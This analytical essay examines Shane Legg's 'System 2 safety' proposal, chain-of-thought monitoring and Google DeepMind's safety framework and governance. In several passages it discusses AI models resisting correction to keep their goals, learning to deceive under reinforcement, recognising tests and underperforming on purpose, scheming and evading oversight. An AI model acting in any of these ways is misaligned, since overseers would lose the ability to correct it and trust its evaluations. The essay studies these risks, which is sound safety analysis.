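World models, reasoning and understanding a set of values are all capabilities, so Legg concluded that safety and capability are inseparable. This is right about a powerful agent acting in the world, which is what he had in mind, but a system can also be safe because it is too weak to do much damage. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) accept this argument for current models in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg coauthored, but they expect that it may soon stop applying. Greater capability also creates the danger, so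 even if a safe AGI has to be very capable, making an AI more capable does not necessarily make it safer.

Competent, ethical people use their understanding, values and reasoning to choose ethical actions. Legg said that a machine with all three could do the same, but this claim needs more support. Under his proposal, developers would put the model in a "cognitive loop", software that guides it through this reasoning before it acts.

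But Legg's list of necessary conditions may leave out the hardest one, which is making the machine act on the right values. His third property only gives it a description of them. A skilled fraudster understands people, reasons well and knows what honesty requires, but deceives people anyway. The people in Legg's comparison choose ethical actions because they already care about being ethical.

### Understanding ethics and following it

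Patel had raised this problem two months before the talk. He said that a capable model will have read Mao and will understand Maoist ethics as well as whatever ethics the experts recommend, and asked what makes it follow the right one. Legg replied that developers have to specify the principles and then check that the system follows them at least as consistently as a group of human experts would.

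Patel then asked whether the default method, rewarding the model whenever it seems to follow the principles, might train it to deceive. Legg agreed that reinforcement had "some dangerous aspects". He thought it more robust to question the system at length about its understanding of ethics, and to have people constantly check its decisions and reasoning once it was in use. He said this was his own view, not Google DeepMind's.

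Checking can reveal whether a system follows its values. If a system fails the check, the developers can withdraw it, as Legg later told Fry, but they still need a way to build one that does follow its values.

Legg also told Patel that an ethical AI should preserve its values, because acting to undermine them would be inconsistent. This is reassuring only if the values were right to begin with. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent may resist correction because correction would make it less able to achieve its current goal, and this applies to bad goals as much as to good ones.

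In a 2024 online debate about the talk, one critic asked how to get a model that robustly tries to obey its instructions. Training might instead give it a mixture of drives that happened to earn rewards, and it might obey in familiar situations but not in new ones. The critic thought it would be easier, though not trivial, to make the model interpret its instructions as people meant them, and to write instructions without the loopholes that programmers and lawmakers often leave.

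A defender of Legg's proposal replied that most alignment research tries to improve a model's quick answers, whereas the proposal adds deliberation. Before acting, the system would predict the results of its plan and compare them with its instructions, so it could reject a bad first response. The defender also wanted developers to keep the instructions narrow and to keep people closely involved.

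Reasoning before acting works well against a careless first answer. It is weaker if the model's aims are wrong, because the same model may review its own proposals. Suppose a model proposes a harmful action in one decision out of 1,000, and its review misses one harmful proposal in 100. If the two failures are independent, the model takes a harmful action in one decision out of 100,000. But if the flaw that led to the proposal also leads the model to approve it, the rate stays close to one in 1,000. For a similar reason, Shah and colleagues want the methods used to monitor a model to differ from those used to train it.

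Someone else objected that a well-behaved AI does not stop other people from using a different one to cause chaos. Attackers may also have the advantage, particularly if the safe system's developers have limited what it can do. Legg's proposal partly answers this, because an AI that reasons about ethics should refuse to help with an attack. But whoever builds the system chooses its values, and the same reasoning process would work equally well with bad ones.

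Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a broader version of this objection in *Misalignment or misuse?*, arguing that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. They think alignment can in principle avoid this side effect, but that preventing a catastrophe will also require methods for controlling AI and, especially, good governance.

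### What changed by December 2025

When Legg first described System 2 safety, most models answered straight away unless somebody prompted them to reason first. By December 2025, the leading developers had reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. On Google DeepMind: The Podcast, Legg said people could now give a model a moral question and watch it reason about the situation.

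He also spoke of System 2 safety and the closely related idea of chain-of-thought monitoring as if they were the same. In System 2 safety, the AI reasons in order to choose an action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes monitoring as the use of a separate automated system to read that reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so that the response can be blocked or reviewed. Legg was one of the paper's many authors.

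Korbak and colleagues explain why such monitoring can work. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which limits how many steps in a row a model can carry out before it produces the next piece of text. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division. Sufficiently difficult plans should therefore leave a written trace, which people can usually read because the models learned to write from human text.

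Research in 2025, including work by Korbak and colleagues and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that models' written reasoning is useful for oversight but can be incomplete or inaccurate, and may not stay readable in future models. Legg similarly warned Fry that people have to check whether the reasoning reflects what the system is really trying to do. If it does, they can distinguish an AI that caused harm by accident from one that intended it. Legg thought people might forgive accidental harm if the AI had tried to do its best in a difficult situation.

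Legg claimed that AI could become more ethical than people. He argued that if a system understood ethics well and reasoned rigorously enough, it could apply its principles more consistently than a person, and perhaps reason about them at a superhuman level. He expects superintelligence and thinks global competition may make it impossible to stop, so he hopes that a system's ethics will improve as its intelligence does.

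Applying principles consistently is good only if the principles are good. Fry pointed out that the principle of saving as many lives as possible works quite well for driverless cars, but a doctor cannot sacrifice one healthy patient to save five others. She asked how to make sure the AI reasons in the right direction. Legg replied that nobody can guarantee this, just as no honest surgeon would promise that an operation is 100% safe. Developers have to test their systems, monitor them in use and withdraw them if they fail too often.

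That answer is sensible about reliability but does not explain how the AI would know that the principle for cars is wrong for hospitals. Most people know at once that the doctor must not do it, even if they cannot say why. Legg acknowledged that instinct and analysis sometimes diverge, as they do in puzzles like this. An AI that always follows the analysis loses a check that often protects people from clever but terrible arguments. Developers would have to build that check into the values they specify.

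### The April 2025 safety paper

Shah and colleagues cover a much broader range of issues than Legg's proposal does. They focus on severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity, and divide the risks into four kinds, which can overlap.

| Risk | What happens | Their approach |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, for example by attacking critical infrastructure | Keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors |
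| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Train the AI under good oversight, and limit the damage if it is misaligned anyway |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that needed maintenance | Leave mostly to ordinary safety engineering |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact badly, and fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm | Leave mostly to new norms and institutions |

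The line between misalignment and mistakes is close to the one that Legg drew for Fry between intended and accidental harm.

The paper is more cautious than Legg about timing. It describes the arrival of powerful AI as highly uncertain but plausible by 2030. It defines powerful AI here as an "Exceptional AGI", level 4 in the Levels of AGI. This is a much higher bar than minimal AGI, so the date is compatible with Legg's forecast. The paper also says that AI might speed up AI research, leaving people little time to react, but it assumes that capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them.

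Since time may be short, the paper proposes an "anytime" approach, using measures that developers can quickly add to the way they already build AI. It leaves out slower, more theoretical work but still describes that work as worth funding. This resembles Legg's view in 2009 that safety work should concentrate on the design that is actually emerging.

The paper adopts only part of System 2 safety. It recommends making an AI's reasoning visible, but as one of several "safer design patterns" that support the main defences and are not enough on their own. Visible reasoning may make a system slower or less capable. The first main defence is to train the model with better oversight, for example by having two copies of an AI show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Legg had told Patel that he saw promise in a similar Google DeepMind project, in which AIs debate what an agent should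 do and people review the debate.

The second defence is to assume that the training may have failed. Shah and colleagues would treat the AI like an employee who might be disloyal, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. In 2023 Legg said that trying to contain or limit a really capable system was "probably not a winning strategy", and that the system had to be ethical from the start. The paper combines the two approaches.

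The paper also recommends training an AI to be corrigible, meaning it cooperates when its developers correct it. Legg's standard of a highly ethical person does not guarantee corrigibility. Such a person might refuse to let an employer change their values, and an AI that reasoned the same way might resist its developers because it was sure it was right. If its ethics really were better than theirs, resisting might even be the ethical choice, but the developers could not easily tell whether that was the case.

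Legg's comparison with surgery is also limited because hospitals can learn from operations that go wrong, while Shah and colleagues argue that developers cannot wait for a severe harm before deciding how to prevent it. One developer also cannot prevent it alone, since an attacker can switch to a less secure company's AI. Shah and colleagues therefore describe their technical work as only half of the picture, and governance as "equally if not more important".

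## How AGI safety is governed inside Google DeepMind

Legg told Fry on Google DeepMind: The Podcast that the company tests each model internally for a while before release, concentrating on risky areas. For example, testers try to trick or force the model into helping with a biological weapon or with hacking. The company then judges how capable the model is in each area and chooses safeguards to match, which Legg said "could mean that we don't release the model". After release, the company monitors the model and withdraws it if necessary.

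In October 2023, Patel asked Legg whether developers should tie specific safety measures to specific capabilities, and pause or slow down if the measures were not in place. Legg thought this sensible but hard to do. He said that Anthropic had published something of this kind and that Google DeepMind was thinking along similar lines. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules linking dangerous capability levels to safeguards.

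### Who can stop a release

DeepMind made its first AGI safety hire in about 2013. Legg told Patel that the researcher agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared that dropping his other research would hurt his career. The company now has whole teams working on safety. Anca Dragan heads AI safety and alignment, and Rohin Shah, first author of the April 2025 safety paper, leads the AGI safety team.

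Several committees also deal with safety. The table draws on Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page and Google's *Progress Report* (2026).

| Body | Who is on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Legg | Works to protect against extreme risks from future AGI |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice-president for responsibility | Checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and advises teams |
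| Launch Review forum | Not stated | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board | Advises the board and management on the long-term effects of AGI |

Google DeepMind had both an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council by September 2024, when Belias (2024), its head of product policy and partnerships, described them in a presentation.

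The Launch Review forum approves releases, so it can presumably refuse them. Legg's council seems to have less formal power. Google DeepMind (2025) described it as analysing AGI risk and making recommendations, and none of these descriptions mentions a veto or the person it reports to. Legg may have more influence in practice because he is a co-founder whose colleagues have known him for years, and he may also sit on the forum. But informal influence depends on who is in charge, which changed in 2026.

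On 5 August, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff about a reorganisation in a message published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Google's Gemini models, and now reports to Pichai. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the company was under pressure at the time, with its next flagship model months late and senior researchers lost to OpenAI and Anthropic.

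Nolan mentions no change to the safety bodies. Legg was still chief AGI scientist in September, and in October Dragan was still presenting the company's safety work, in a post with Raluca Ada Popa titled *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). This suggests continuity but does not show that the councils kept the same members or influence.

Kavukcuoglu, who has to get Gemini models out on time, now also runs the company day to day. Hassabis faced a similar conflict, as the head of any AI company does. This conflict would matter less if outsiders knew who sits on the Launch Review forum and whether its members can overrule Kavukcuoglu.

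### From a test result to a decision

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the current rules. They centre on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For example, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

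Staff begin by working out how such harm might occur. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, they identified plausible weapons scenarios using public literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement. Google DeepMind said in its report on the model that its estimates of harm were highly uncertain because there is little historical data. It used the estimates to decide which scenarios to prioritise.

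The next step is a set of tests called early warning evaluations. Testers give the model suitable tools and extra computing power, so the results reflect what a determined user could get out of it. Google also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, in case a model passes the critical level before the next full assessment.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model reaches the critical level for hacking when it can complete nine of the ten stages of a serious attack, and models typically gain two stages between assessments. An alert threshold of seven stages would give just enough warning. When a model crosses the threshold, experts examine how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If they decide the model is still far from that level, the plan may simply be to move the threshold. This makes sense when a test proves too easy, but a company in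 a hurry could also do it to dismiss a warning.

If the model has reached the critical level, staff add safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring and checks on users' identities. They then test those safeguards by attacking them, and write a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" has to accept the safety case before Google releases the model. Separate security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards.

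Google concluded that Gemini 3 was safe to release. The company gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside companies, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a newer flagship model and applies the framework to AI research as well as to weapons, hacking and manipulation. The framework has two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the first when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The report's main findings were that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that parts of the work were becoming automated but people remained involved.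 These findings imply that Argon was below both levels.

A model reaches the first of these levels only after the acceleration has happened, so any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold. Google has better evidence about acceleration than about weapons, because it can measure its own rate of progress.

The report also has a section on whether Argon could recognise a test and deliberately do badly. This possibility undermines the whole procedure because a model that hid its abilities could stay below the alert threshold and never trigger the later steps.

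### What the rules allow

The framework only partly answers Patel's question about pausing. If a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands, Google has to show that its safeguards are adequate before releasing it externally. It does not have to show this before using the model internally or developing it further, as long as it considers the weights secure enough. The rules are stricter for dangers from AI research and from misaligned models, where risky internal uses also need approval. But Google does not commit under either set of rules to stop developing a model because it has become too capable.

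The framework provides for monitoring after release and for updating the risk assessment and safeguards. It does not set out when Google would withdraw a model, which Legg had told Fry might be necessary.

When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, Google may also consider what other companies have released. If a public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing another probably adds little harm. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of the problem, writing that some safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

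### How the framework changed

The May 2024 version of the Frontier Safety Framework had critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AI policy document database AGORA. In February 2025 the company added deceptive alignment, the danger that an AI will hide its real aims from the people overseeing it. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation and, according to Google DeepMind (2025), sharpened its definitions of the critical levels and expanded its risk assessment.

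Version 3.1 followed in April 2026 and dropped the separate area for autonomy. It recommends stronger protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups, and introduces "tracked capability levels" for significant but not severe harm. A model reaches one of these levels when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google must then assess the danger periodically, including from its own internal use of the model.

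The framework gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a safeguard that Google might add at that point. This matches the checking in Legg's System 2 safety, but the framework does not require models to do the ethical reasoning.

### Criticism

A member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reviewed the new version of the framework in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). The reviewer welcomed the tracked levels and the tighter security but called the governance section thin. In that section, a single paragraph, Google DeepMind states that Google has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems, but does not explain who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The reviewer also wanted a clearer line between "significant" and "severe" harm, and firmer commitments about when outsiders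 will check the company's work.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models were not capable of scheming, or secretly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and found new concerns serious enough to affect its scope. They point out that developers who write their own safety cases have a conflict of interest and tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. The criticism matters for the whole framework because Google relies on a safety case when a model reaches a critical level. Google deserves credit for publishing this one, which allowed outsiders to find the flaws.

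The best-known complaint is that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company had promised to be open about its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but a week later Google still hadn't published the card.

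When the card did appear, an AI governance expert called it meagre. Google replied that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI policy specialist, warned that this might leave out versions Google had adapted for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity. These versions can behave very differently from the original model.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. They disagreed partly about what counts as a release, because Google had labelled the March version experimental. That is a weak defence when the public can already use the model, since test results are published so that outsiders can judge the risk while there is still time to object.

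The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Google DeepMind a C in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. These grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they may underrate a company that tests carefully but publishes little.

Google has since reported more promptly. It made Gemini 4 Argon available to everyone on 13 October 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates Argon's card the same day. The full safety report also came out that month. Better reporting addresses the complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it does not establish who can block a release.

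### "Everything else"

Although Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, he told Fry that his main focus was now the issues other than safety that will remain if AGI arrives and is reasonably safe for its level of capability.

Legg said Google DeepMind had a group studying whether an AGI would be conscious. He did not think the models of 2025 were. He had asked leading experts to imagine a future "Gemini 10" in a humanoid robot that learns, combines information from several senses, remembers its past and talks about its consciousness. Some thought it would probably be conscious and others thought it probably would not, but none was certain. Legg noted that people can already prompt models to talk about their consciousness, so what a machine says about itself would do little to settle the question. He was sure only that people would disagree, and he wondered how society would cope with that.

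Another part is the economy, in which most people now contribute physical or mental labour in return for access to resources. Legg thought this arrangement might stop working if machines could do much of the labour. He expected AGI to produce far more goods and services, so he saw the problem as distributing wealth rather than creating it. He called for more thought about how to distribute it but proposed no system of his own. This may be harder than his account suggests, because people whose labour nobody needs also lose much of their power to demand a share.

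Legg told the vice-chancellors of the Russell Group, an association of leading British research universities, that AGI would be here in ten years and asked them to get every department to take it seriously. He argued that law, medicine, engineering and economics all study activities that depend on human intelligence, so each has to reconsider its subject if machine intelligence becomes cheap and abundant. He sounded more certain in that talk than in his forecasts, which leave room for AGI to take longer.

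Fry asked whether this felt like March 2020, when experts were warning about the pandemic while other people were still going to the pub. Legg said it did a bit. He agreed that people are usually right to ignore predictions of enormous change, because most don't come true, but he thought they should look at what is driving the change before dismissing a prediction. His point is fair, but it will persuade only people who already find his account of the drivers convincing.

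### The DeepMind Institute and the call to slow down

Legg now has a public outlet for these questions in the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays by Google DeepMind researchers, others at Google and outsiders. He edits it and is one of its three directors, with Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. The launch essay lists cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, along with the possible loss of control over future AI systems that improve themselves.

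According to Constantin, the institute tells readers not to treat its essays as Google's official view, and its launch essay warns that contributors will not always agree. That may give writers some freedom, but all three directors hold senior posts at Google or its parent company, so the institute lacks the independence a university or outside charity could have. A good test of its independence would be whether the directors publish a serious criticism of Google DeepMind's own safety practices.

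Legg has supported outside limits on AI companies. In April 2025 he said that AGI would be a very powerful technology and that it "can and should be regulated", according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). At the time, governments were losing interest in AI risk and worrying more about falling behind other countries.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow its releases of frontier models without pausing them. A few days later Legg told the Financial Times that AI capabilities must not outpace safety controls. He called Amodei's idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering".

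Legg's support was mild and committed Google to nothing. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals and might not make the world much safer, so his caution is understandable. But he did not say what Google would want from other companies before it agreed to slow down. Two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the company's next frontier model in *Gemini 4 Argon*, and the model went on general release 13 days after that.
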